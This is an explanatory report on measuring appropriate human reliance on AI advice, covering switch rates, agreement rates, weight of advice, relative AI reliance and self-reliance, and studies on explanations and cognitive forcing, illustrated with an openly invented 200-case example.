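# Measuring Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice: Switch Rates, Relative Reliance Scores, and Whether to Calibrate Beliefs or Actions

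## What an experiment on AI advice records

Appropriate reliance on AI advice means following an AI system's recommendations when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. It matters wherever a program recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision, as when a doctor screening for breast cancer or a bank officer deciding on a loan sees an AI prediction. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction reproduce such situations in experiments, count what people do with the advice, and turn the counts into scores. The field is young. For *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched two databases for studies that measure appropriate reliance through people's behaviour and narrowed 729 search results to 22 papers, most of them from 2023 to 2025.

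Designers of decision-support systems increasingly treat these scores as goals, so it matters what each one counts. There is also a dispute over whether designers should aim to make people's beliefs about the AI accurate or their use of its advice appropriate. Achieving one does not guarantee the other. Both issues depend on an experiment's raw record of who answered what, and at which point.

### Decide, receive advice, decide again

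The standard procedure comes from psychology. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced the judge-advisor system in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. One person, the judge, answers a question, receives an answer from another person, the advisor, and then gives a final answer for which the judge alone is responsible. According to Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, this filled a gap between studies of group decisions, which mostly looked at partners with equal roles, and studies of individual decisions, which left out the interaction between people. A patient who hears a doctor's recommendation fits neither kind of study, because the doctor advises and the patient decides.

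Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, had 30 students estimate the years of fifteen historical events, including the opening of the Suez Canal. After answering all fifteen questions, the students saw each one again with their own earlier estimate and an estimate from an unnamed other student. In Yaniv's sample question, the first estimate is 1905 and the advisor's is 1830. The participant could keep 1905, adopt 1830 or choose a year in between, and earned a small bonus for each final estimate with a lower than average error. Participants did not learn the correct answers during the experiment. For each question, the researcher has the first estimate, the advice, the final estimate and the true year (1869 for the canal). Seeing a question again might change some answers even without advice, but in over 95% of cases the final estimate lay between the first one and the advisor's,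 which suggests that the advice caused most of the change.

Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies from management and psychology in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*. In the typical laboratory procedure they describe, participants give an opinion, receive advice, and then can revise their opinion. They also describe how this leaves out most of ordinary advice-taking. Participants usually can't choose whether to receive advice, they decide within minutes, and they have no past or future relationship with the advisor. Treffenstädt notes that in many studies the advisor is only a series of computer-generated numbers or answers from earlier experiments. These simplifications are a real weakness for a theory of how people advise each other, but they made the procedure easy to carry over to AI, where the advisor is a program anyway.

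*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants first chose an answer and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction, and half of the participants also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. Finally, they could keep or change their answer, and they rated their confidence again. Each right answer earned 12 cents on top of a fixed payment.

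The *initial decision* is what the person decides alone, the *advice* is what the AI then recommends, and the *final decision* is what the person decides after seeing the advice. A *disagreement case* is one where the initial decision and the advice differ.

Researchers call this order of events the sequential procedure. In the concurrent procedure, the advice is on the screen from the start and the person answers once. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential procedure and 4 a concurrent one, with some papers containing experiments of both kinds. Yaniv et al. (2012) draw a related contrast for advice between people: some decision makers form their own view before hearing others and then have to revise it, while others start with hardly any prior knowledge and only have to combine what they hear. A concurrent experiment does not record any view participants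 may have formed on their own, so the researcher cannot tell whether a person changed their mind or would have given the same answer without the AI. A separate group working without advice can show how people perform alone on average, but not what this person would have answered on this case. The choice of procedure can also change people's behaviour, and therefore the scores.

### Trust, stated belief and reliance

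Keeping or changing an answer is a behaviour, but much earlier research studied trust instead. The usual account of how the two relate comes from work on automation such as autopilots and industrial controllers. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent can be a machine or another person. They treat reliance as a behaviour and link it to trust through a model taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Information and experience shape people's beliefs about the automation, those beliefs shape their trust, trust inclines them towards an intention, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow.

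Circumstances often keep people from relying on automation they trust. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, and cases in which engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Schemmer and colleagues use the example of a bank advisor to show that trust and reliance can differ. A customer who distrusts the advisor may still take the recommended option because it seems the best available, and a customer who trusts the advisor in general may decide that a particular piece of advice is wrong.

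A *stated belief* is a person's report of how likely the AI, or they themselves, are to be right, for instance that the AI gets about eight in ten of these cases right. Unlike an attitude, a stated belief about the AI can be checked against its actual record. The hotel-review experiment collected stated beliefs as participants' confidence ratings for their own answers, and measured reliance by whether they kept or changed those answers. A closing questionnaire with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" was meant to capture trust.

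Of the 22 papers in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 recorded subjective measures, most often confidence, as well as what participants did. Raees and Papangelis warn that a person can report high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them, and such a report doesn't show whether the person follows the right recommendations and rejects the wrong ones.

### From maximum use to appropriate use

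For a long time, research on AI advice mostly looked for ways to make people follow more of it, under names such as acceptance, compliance and utilisation. Schemmer and colleagues give three reasons why this goal stopped making sense. First, earlier studies often assumed perfect advice, which is reasonable for a program that does arithmetic, but modern AI handles harder tasks and makes mistakes on them. A person who accepts all its advice accepts the mistakes too, like a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer but misses it because of wrong advice. Second, interests have changed. A financial advisor on commission gains whenever a client accepts advice and has no reason to help clients tell good advice from bad, but an organisation that builds an AI advisor to improve its own decisions has every reason to help its users do so. Third, people and AI systems are often good at different cases,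 so the two together could outperform either alone.

Earlier work on automation documented problems from relying on it too much and too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also mention paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. They use the established terms *misuse* for relying on automation inappropriately and *disuse* for rejecting what it can do. Papers on AI mostly use the terms over-reliance and under-reliance.

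This report illustrates the arithmetic with invented data from one user, who works through 200 cases under the sequential procedure. Each case has two possible answers. Later sections use the same user for every score.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial decision right | 112 | 28 | 140 |
| Initial decision wrong | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Alone, the user is right in 140 of 200 cases (70%) and the AI in 160 (80%). Each case has only two possible answers, so the user and the AI disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, which happens in 28 + 48 = 76 cases. In the 48 cases where only the AI is right, the user switches to its answer 36 times. In the 28 where only the user is right, the user keeps the right answer 21 times and switches to the wrong one 7 times. The user never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, so the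 112 cases where both are right stay right. The final decisions are therefore right in 112 + 36 + 21 = 169 cases, or 84.5%.

Schemmer and colleagues call this kind of result complementary team performance, meaning that the person with advice is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. Accepting every recommendation could not have produced it, because the final decisions would then have been the AI's, with 160 right answers instead of 169.

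Complementary performance is a demanding standard. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw explanations were right on 53.85% of reviews alone and 56.30% with advice. The AI was right on 50%, because the researchers had picked equal numbers of its successes and failures. Although the participants' final accuracy was higher than the AI's, it did not differ significantly from their accuracy alone, so Schemmer and colleagues concluded that they had not reached complementary performance.

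Whether a person can do better than the AI depends on the kind of errors it makes. If the errors are random, with no pattern a person could notice, the best policy is always to follow whichever of the two is more accurate on average. Schemmer and colleagues cite an extreme case from earlier automation research, in which constant reliance would be appropriate because the machine is 99% reliable and the person is right half the time. Judging case by case helps only when some of the errors are systematic and the person can spot them. The user in the example evidently spots some, since they switch to the AI's answer in 36 of the 48 disagreements where the AI is right and in only 7 of the 28 where it is wrong.

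### Eight patterns and three views of what is appropriate

If more use is not the goal, researchers need a rule for deciding when it is good to follow or reject advice. Each case in a sequential experiment contains an initial decision, a piece of advice and a final decision, and each of these can be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) set out side by side the labels that three schools of measurement give these patterns, and Raees and Papangelis use the same scheme. The table below shows the labels and the number of cases of each pattern in the running example.

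| Initial decision | Advice | Final decision | Cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 12 | Over-reliance | no label | Detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | no label | Beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | 12 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
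| wrong | right | right | 36 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | 7 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | 21 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | no label | Detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | 112 | Appropriate reliance | no label | Beneficial reliance |

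Under the traditional view, accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, rejecting right advice is under-reliance, and everything else is appropriate. In a two-option task, the appropriate cases are all the right final decisions, 169 in the example, so the share of appropriate reliance equals final accuracy. This view works for concurrent experiments because it needs only the advice, the final decision and the truth. Casolin and colleagues regard the missing initial decision as its main flaw, because without it the researcher cannot separate real reliance from an outcome that would have happened anyway. In the example, the user ends up with the AI's right answer in 148 cases but already had it in 112 of them. Of the 19 cases of over-reliance, the user was already wrong before seeing the advice in 12 and switched from a right answer in only 7. Schemmer and colleagues consider that difference an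 ethical one, which seems right, since someone who would have failed without help is in a different position from someone whom the AI misled.

Their own proposal, the appropriateness view, keeps only the four patterns in which the initial decision and the advice disagree. They drop two of the other patterns because, when the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. In the other two, the person abandons an answer that the AI has confirmed, which they see as more like collaboration than reliance. (This treats two wrong answers as the same answer, which is always true with two options but may be false with more.) Of the remaining 76 cases in the example, the 36 right switches and the 21 right refusals count as appropriate. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the proportion of right switches among the cases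 where only the AI was right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is the proportion of right refusals among the cases where only the person was right.

The measure leaves out 124 of the 200 cases, including the 12 in which both parties were wrong. Agreement may do harm in those 12 cases if it stops a person from rechecking a wrong answer, but this view has no label for that harm. Schemmer and colleagues also apply "appropriate reliance" to a whole set of decisions. In that sense, a person either achieves it or doesn't, depending on whether there is complementary performance, as there is in the running example.

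The dominance view, from Cabitza and colleagues, is about the technology's influence on the person, and researchers often apply it to high-stakes work. It has a label for each of the eight patterns. The four with a right final decision, which count as appropriate in the traditional view, are labeled "beneficial", but the second half of each label also depends on the initial decision. Cabitza and colleagues compare patterns by their odds, the number of cases that show a pattern divided by the number that do not. Their measure of *detrimental algorithmic aversion* is the odds of detrimental self-reliance divided by the odds of beneficial over-reliance. A value below 1 means that people who start out wrong take right advice more often than they refuse it. *Automation bias* is the odds of detrimental over-reliance divided by the odds of beneficial self-reliance. A value above 1 means that people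 who start out right follow wrong advice more often than they resist it.

Raees and Papangelis found the traditional view in 10 of their 22 papers, the appropriateness view in another 10 and the dominance view in 2. The three views define "over-reliance" differently. Under the traditional view, it means ending up with the AI's wrong answer. Schemmer and colleagues use it only when the person had the right answer first. In the dominance labels, it covers any switch from one's own answer to the AI's, including switches that help. The user in the running example over-relies 19 times by the traditional definition, 7 times by Schemmer and colleagues' definition and 43 times by Cabitza and colleagues' dominance labels.

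## Agreement rates, switch rates and the weight given to advice

The simplest scores for a person's use of advice don't depend on who was right. The *agreement rate*, which some papers call the agreement fraction or adherence, is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's advice. The *switch rate* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer.

In the running example, the user and the AI agree from the start in 124 of the 200 cases, and the user switches in 43 of the 76 disagreement cases. The final decision therefore matches the advice in 124 + 43 = 167 cases, for an agreement rate of 83.5%. The switch rate is 43/76, or 56.6%.

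Both numbers describe the same 43 switches. The agreement rate is higher because it also includes the cases in which the user had nothing to decide. If *a* is the share of cases where the initial decision already matches the advice, and nobody abandons an answer that the AI agrees with, then

agreement rate = *a* + (1 − *a*) × switch rate.

In the example, the agreement rate is 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.566 = 0.835. A user who never looked at the advice would still agree with it 62% of the time. If a new interface raised the switch rate by ten points, the agreement rate would rise by only 3.8 points.

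### Weight of advice

Many tasks ask for a number instead of a choice, and people can then move part of the way towards the advice. Psychologists who study advice measure this movement with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

In Yaniv's sample question about the Suez Canal, the first estimate was 1905 and the advice was 1830. A participant who then answers 1880 has moved 25 of the 75 years toward the advice, a weight of 0.33. Keeping 1905 gives a weight of 0, and adopting 1830 gives a weight of 1.

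The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. A researcher has to drop such cases or assign them a value by convention. Dropping them leaves out any effect of hearing one's own answer confirmed. When the advice nearly equals the first estimate, the ratio can be very large. If the advisor says 1904 and the participant moves from 1905 to 1895, the weight is 10, and a few values like that can dominate an average. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, used the same ratio under the name "influence" for people who estimated how likely criminal defendants were to be re-arrested. They took each participant's median ratio, which limits the effect of extreme values.

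Weights can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when the advice is far away. A participant who overshoots, going from 1905 past the advised 1830 to 1815, has a weight of 1.2. One who reacts against the advice and moves to 1920 has a weight of −0.2. Some versions of the formula lose the minus sign. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, print the ratio with absolute values, so moving 15 years away from the advice scores 0.2, the same as moving 15 years towards it. They also print a ratio with the distance between the advice and the final estimate as the numerator. That reverses the scale, with 0 for full adoption and 1 for no movement, so readers comparing weights across papers need to check which formula each one uses.

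A higher weight isn't necessarily better. The canal opened in 1869, so the first estimate was 36 years too late and the advice 39 years too early. Adopting the advice would have made the answer slightly worse, while going halfway would have left it a year and a half off. A mean weight of 0.5 can come from someone who always goes halfway, or from someone who fully adopts the advice half the time and ignores it otherwise.

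When a decision has two options, coded as 0 and 1, the weight of advice is 1 if the person switches to the AI's answer and 0 if they don't. It is undefined if the person and the AI initially agree. The switch rate is therefore the average weight of advice over the cases where they initially disagree.

### The experiments that made the two rates standard

Agreement and switch rates became the usual measures of reliance on AI through a few experiments published between 2019 and 2021. Most were designed to study trust and used the two rates as behavioural signs of it.

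Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 online participants to predict, for 40 real speed-dating encounters, whether one person wanted to see the other again. For each encounter, participants made their own prediction, saw the model's, and then gave a final answer. Some participants read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, and the rest were given no accuracy figure. Everyone saw the same model predictions. Halfway through, participants saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% for everyone.

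Before the feedback, participants who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally followed it more often than those who had read 70% or less or had received no figure. The claimed accuracy accounted for 3.6% of the variation between participants in agreement rates and 6.1% in switch rates. After the feedback, these figures fell to 0.7% and 1.4%. The effect was probably larger on switch rates because agreement rates also vary with how often each participant's own answer happens to match the model's, which a claim about accuracy cannot change. A bonus of 10 cents per right answer had no detectable effect on either rate.

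Two further experiments varied the accuracy that participants observed. In one, with 757 people, the model was right on either 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases. Among people who saw it perform at 55%, the accuracy they had originally read, 60% or 90%, no longer made a significant difference. In the other, with 1,042 people, Yin and colleagues widened the gap between the claims to 50% and 90%, and the claim again made a difference, even at 55% observed accuracy. Observed accuracy affected how often people followed the model whichever claim they had read.

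These results show that people respond to information about accuracy, but not whether they follow the right predictions. The task gave little reason to check this, because only 68 of the 1,994 participants in the first experiment were at least as accurate as the model before the feedback. Nearly everyone else would have done better by always copying it, so a higher switch rate looked like an improvement.

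In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) wanted participants and the AI to be more closely matched in accuracy. Their 72 participants used eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants alone were right 65% of the time, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, expressed as the number of times out of ten it was correct on similar people.

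People who saw these confidence statements switched more often overall, mainly because they switched more when the AI's confidence was above 80%. Without the statements, people switched at about the same rate whatever the AI's confidence. Displaying confidence therefore affected reliance as intended, but it did not significantly change final accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for both the AI and the participants. People seldom disagreed with the AI when its confidence was high, and their own answers were no better than the AI's when its confidence was low. The experiment had only nine people in each of eight conditions, so it could also have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

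Zhang and colleagues call the switch rate the stricter measure because it counts only deliberate changes. In their experiment, when a participant and the AI gave the same answer, the software automatically made it final, which raised the agreement rate. In a follow-up with nine more people, they compared showing the AI's confidence, explaining each prediction, and doing neither. The switch rates differed significantly, but the agreement rates did not. Their term "switch percentage" covers two quantities. Half the original participants never saw the AI's prediction and could only choose whether to hand over the decision. For them, the percentage is the share of all cases they handed over, so it can't be compared with the other half's percentage, which is a share of disagreements.

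Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, studied how people rely on an AI when they aren't told how accurate it is. They used a speed-dating task with 301 participants and 30 cases. In a pilot study, people had felt sure of their answers on the first 20 cases, and at least 80% of them had given the same answer on each. Lu and Yin built three models that matched this majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of the 20 cases. Every model was right on exactly 14 of them, so the models differed in how often they agreed with people but not in accuracy. All three gave identical advice on the last ten cases.

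Participants whose model had agreed with them more often followed it more on those last ten cases, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The lowest and highest groups differed by 0.34 standard deviations in agreement rate and 0.49 in switch rate. Lu and Yin conclude that people without feedback judge a model's accuracy by how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. They warn that people may then rely on models that share their biases and neglect models that could correct them.

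This effect disappeared in their second experiment, in which 466 people learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Reliance then depended on the accuracy figure, with no significant effect of earlier agreement. A third experiment with 402 people, again without feedback, varied how sure people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreement on cases where people felt sure reduced their reliance only if they had also felt sure on the cases where the model agreed with them.

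Later evidence for this shortcut is weaker. Fogliato and colleagues had 493 people make re-arrest predictions and set the algorithm to match each participant's own answer on 9, 5 or 1 of ten hard cases. Earlier agreement had little effect on how often people followed the algorithm. Reliance rose only between the low and medium levels of agreement, and only when people received no feedback on outcomes. Feedback lowered reliance. In the low-agreement group, for instance, the agreement rate was 66% with feedback and 76% without it. Lu and Yin varied agreement on cases where people felt sure, while Fogliato and colleagues varied it on cases where people were likely to be uncertain, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Fogliato and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect small effects.

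More recent work examines individual disagreements as well as overall rates. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which each additional point of confidence in a person's first answer lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. This makes sense if confident people are usually right. Participants were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer, although the researchers had told them that the AI's past accuracy was about 76%.

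### What a switch rate mixes together

A switch can correct a mistake or introduce one, and the switch rate counts both. In a two-option task, a short identity separates them. Let *w* be the share of disagreement cases in which the AI is right, which is 48/76 or 63.2% in the example. In those cases, the user switches at the rate given by RAIR, the share of right switches, which is 36/48 or 75%. In all other disagreement cases, the user is right, and a switch means giving up a right answer. That happens at the rate 1 − RSR, where RSR is the share of right refusals (21/28, also 75%). Adding the two parts gives

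switch rate = *w* × RAIR + (1 − *w*) × (1 − RSR),

which in the example is 0.632 × 0.75 + 0.368 × 0.25 = 0.566.

Final accuracy on the same disagreement cases is *w* × RAIR + (1 − *w*) × RSR. The switch rate formula is the same except that it has 1 − RSR in place of RSR. Accuracy therefore improves both when users get better at accepting right advice, which raises the switch rate, and when they get better at refusing wrong advice, which lowers it.

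The table compares the user in the running example with three others who face the same 200 cases. One of the three ignores the details of each case and switches at random in 56.6% of disagreements, so that user's figures are averages over many repetitions.

| User | Right switches (of 48) | Right refusals (of 28) | Switch rate | Agreement rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 36 | 21 | 56.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% |
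| Switches at random at the same rate | 27.2 | 12.2 | 56.6% | 83.5% | 75.7% |
| As in the example, but refuses all wrong advice | 36 | 28 | 47.4% | 80.0% | 88.0% |
| As in the example, but accepts all right advice | 48 | 21 | 72.4% | 89.5% | 90.5% |

The random switcher has the same switch rate and agreement rate as the user in the running example but is almost nine percentage points less accurate. It is also less accurate than the AI alone, which is right in 80% of cases. The two users differ in accuracy only because they switch on different disagreements.

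A designer can't fix the problem by aiming for an ideal switch rate either. A user who made the right choice in every disagreement would switch in 48 of the 76 cases (63.2%), because that is how often the AI is right. A user who picked 48 cases at random would have the same switch rate.

Because the identity includes *w*, the switch rate can change even when the user's behaviour doesn't. If the AI were right in 90% of disagreements, a user with the same RAIR and RSR would switch in 70% of them. A difference in switch rates between two studies may therefore reflect their cases more than their participants. In tasks with more than two options, the person and the AI can also disagree when both are wrong. Switching in those cases raises the switch rate without changing accuracy.

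Lu and Yin's analysis already addressed this by separating the switch rate when the model was right from the switch rate when it was wrong. In their two-option task, the first is RAIR and the second is 1 − RSR. Both tended to rise with earlier agreement, so people were following the model more, without any clear sign that they were choosing better when to follow it. The overall switch rate could not have shown whether their judgment had improved.

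### Where the two rates are still useful

Reviewers no longer accept agreement and switch rates as measures of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis's review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switching. Campagner and colleagues also consider agreement and switch rates insufficient. In four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, they found agreement rates of up to 81%, but the AI's influence on decision quality varied widely.

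The rates still work well for Yin and colleagues' purpose, which was to find out whether a piece of information changes how much people rely on advice. Their randomly assigned groups saw the same cases and predictions, so a difference in switch rates had to come from what the researchers had told them. Judging whether the change was an improvement also requires knowing the correct answers to the cases.

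Sometimes the right answers are unavailable. Lu and Yin point out that the results of a long-term investment take years to arrive, and that a college never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. An organisation then can't calculate accuracy, RAIR or RSR, but it can still compute the agreement rate from a record of the advice and the final decisions, and the switch rate if it also records initial decisions. An agreement rate that climbs towards 100% may mean that staff have stopped checking the advice, or that the AI has improved and staff now agree with it for good reasons. Initial decisions help to tell these apart, since in the second case staff would increasingly reach the AI's answer before seeing it.

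At the extremes, the switch rate has a clear meaning even when the right answers are unknown. If nobody ever switches, the organisation is paying for a system that changes no decisions. If everybody always switches, the final decisions are the AI's. Between these extremes, the same switch rate can occur with very different levels of accuracy, and how different depends on the base rates.

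## Accuracy split by whether the AI was right and whether the user first agreed

A researcher who knows the right answers can measure final accuracy, as 16 of the 22 papers in Raees and Papangelis's review do. The user in the running example ends up wrong in 31 of 200 cases, but that total doesn't show whether the user follows too much bad advice or ignores too much good advice. Researchers therefore split accuracy, either by whether the advice was right or by whether the person and the AI agreed at first.

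### Two splits of the same 200 decisions

The user in the running example is right in 148 of the 160 cases where the AI is right (92.5%) and in 21 of the 40 where it is wrong (52.5%).

The other split is by whether the user initially agreed with the AI. In the 124 cases of agreement, the user's final answer is right 112 times (90.3%). In the 76 cases of disagreement, it is right 57 times (75%), 36 times because the user correctly switched to the AI's answer and 21 times because the user correctly refused to switch. These two percentages are the *agreement-conditioned accuracy*.

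The table compares these figures with what the same user would score by ignoring all the advice or by following all of it.

| Cases | Number | Final accuracy | If the user ignored all advice | If the user followed all advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 160 | 92.5% | 70.0% | 100% |
| AI wrong | 40 | 52.5% | 70.0% | 0% |
| Agreed at first | 124 | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Disagreed at first | 76 | 75.0% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
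| All | 200 | 84.5% | 70.0% | 80.0% |

An interface that only makes people follow more advice will raise accuracy when the AI is right and lower it when the AI is wrong, without making anyone better at telling good advice from bad. That ability, which researchers call discrimination, has clearly improved only if accuracy rises in one of these cases and doesn't fall in the other.

Accuracy after initial agreement is the same in all three columns because this user never changes an answer that the AI confirms. It depends on how often the user and the AI are right when they agree, and doesn't measure how the user handles advice. Accuracy after disagreement reflects the user's choices, and here it is 75%, higher than the user would get by ignoring all advice or following all of it. Five of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use accuracy after disagreement, and Campagner and colleagues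 list its formula among the existing measures of reliance.

Accuracy after disagreement still combines two skills, accepting right advice and refusing wrong advice. A user who accepted all 48 pieces of right advice but refused only 9 of the 28 wrong ones would also score 75%, as would a user who refused all 28 wrong ones but accepted only 29 of the 48 right ones. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance distinguish these users by splitting the disagreement cases further and measuring each skill separately.

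### One name, several denominators

Many papers report errors instead of accuracy. *Over-reliance* is then the share of wrong advice that the person ends up following, which is 19 of 40 cases, or 47.5%, in the example. *Under-reliance* is the share of right advice that the person ends up rejecting, which is 12 of 160 cases, or 7.5%. In a two-option task, each error rate is 100% minus the corresponding accuracy. Raees and Papangelis found over-reliance in 13 of their 22 papers and under-reliance in 8.

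Other researchers use different denominators. Schemmer and colleagues' narrower definition of over-reliance divides by the 28 cases where only the user was right. Accuracy after disagreement divides by all 76 disagreements, and its numerator excludes the 7 wrong switches and 12 missed corrections. Cabitza and colleagues compute their odds over all cases.

| Denominator | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
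|---|---|---|
| All advice of that kind (wrong or right) | 19/40 = 47.5% | 12/160 = 7.5% |
| Only cases where the advice was wrong and the user first right, or the reverse | 7/28 = 25.0% | 12/48 = 25.0% |
| All initial disagreements | 7/76 = 9.2% | 12/76 = 15.8% |
| All cases | 7/200 = 3.5% | 12/200 = 6.0% |

The choice of denominator can reverse which problem looks larger. The top row shows mainly over-reliance, at more than six times the rate of under-reliance. The second row shows that the user is equally good at resisting wrong advice and accepting right advice. The last two rows show under-reliance as the larger problem. A designer who read only the top row would probably add warnings about the AI's mistakes, while one who read only the third might encourage people to use the AI more.

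These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The 47.5% is how often a wrong recommendation ends in a wrong diagnosis, which a hospital may want to know, while a designer may care more about the 25%, which is how often the AI's advice leads people to abandon a right answer. The shares of all cases show how many errors of each kind to expect in a day's work. Over-reliance rates can be compared across papers only when the papers use the same denominator.

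### Explanations and wrong advice

The split by whether the AI was right became influential through research on explanations. Many designers had hoped that people who saw an AI's reasons for its recommendations would notice when those reasons were bad. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed earlier experiments that seemed to support this hope and found that the AI alone had outperformed the people it assisted, even when they saw explanations. In one study of deceptive reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, while the AI was right 87.0% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate, an explanation raises people's accuracy even if it only persuades them to agree with the AI.

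Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks, with about 100 people in each condition after screening. In two tasks, participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was mostly positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, and people in pilot studies scored 87% on the beer reviews and 85% on the book reviews. The third task had 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), each with four options. The AI got 65% right, and people in a pilot study got 67%.

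Some participants worked alone. The rest saw the AI's recommendation and confidence from the start, and most also saw an explanation. One type of explanation supported only the recommended answer, by highlighting the words in a review that favoured it or, for LSAT questions, by giving a short written argument. A second type also supported the AI's next most likely answer. A third, which Bansal and colleagues call adaptive, supported the next most likely answer only when the AI's confidence was low. Some groups saw highlights that one of the researchers had chosen by hand, to test whether better explanations would help.

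Participants learned after each question whether they had been right. In the review tasks they earned 5 cents per right answer, plus a bonus for accuracy above 90%. The AI was right 84% of the time, so nobody could earn the bonus just by copying it.

In all three tasks, people with AI help were more accurate on average than people alone or the AI alone. On beer reviews, participants who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, against 82% for people alone. Participants who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer scored 88%, and adding this explanation made no statistically significant difference in any task. The adaptive explanations and the hand-picked highlights did no better.

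On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. The explanations made people more willing to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. Explanations that presented both answers made people agree less when the AI was unsure, but did not significantly improve final accuracy. Bansal and colleagues point out that a person who correctly doubts the AI on a hard question still has to solve it.

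For book reviews, however, explaining the recommended answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes in this task were on reviews that people working alone usually got right, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these obvious errors and became more cautious. Participants' comments fit this explanation. Among those whose comments the researchers coded, 30% of book-review participants said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT.

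Accuracy when the AI is wrong is measured on few questions, though. The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews, and everyone doing that task saw the same eight mistakes. The LSAT task had seven. Recruiting more participants makes the average on those questions more precise, but it doesn't show whether eight other mistakes would have given the same pattern. Because there are so few mistakes, effects on wrong advice also barely change overall accuracy. A five-point drop on eight of 50 reviews lowers it by only 0.8 points. Other researchers have since compared Bansal and colleagues' published data with the performance of an ideally rational decision-maker.

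### Making people think before they accept

If people follow explanations without examining them, a designer can try to make them stop and think. Researchers call measures meant to do this *cognitive forcing functions*, and examples from medicine include checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether these measures reduce over-reliance on AI in *To Trust or to Think*.

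The 199 online participants saw pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer, choosing from about ten options at each step. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the others, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

Some participants had no AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs made people click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it. Each participant used two designs in turn, with 12 scored meals in each, and the AI was wrong on three of the 12.

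The table shows how accurately people picked the ingredient to replace. It combines the three forcing designs because Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among them.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | n/a | 64% | 48% |
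| Gave another wrong answer | n/a | 27% | 26% |

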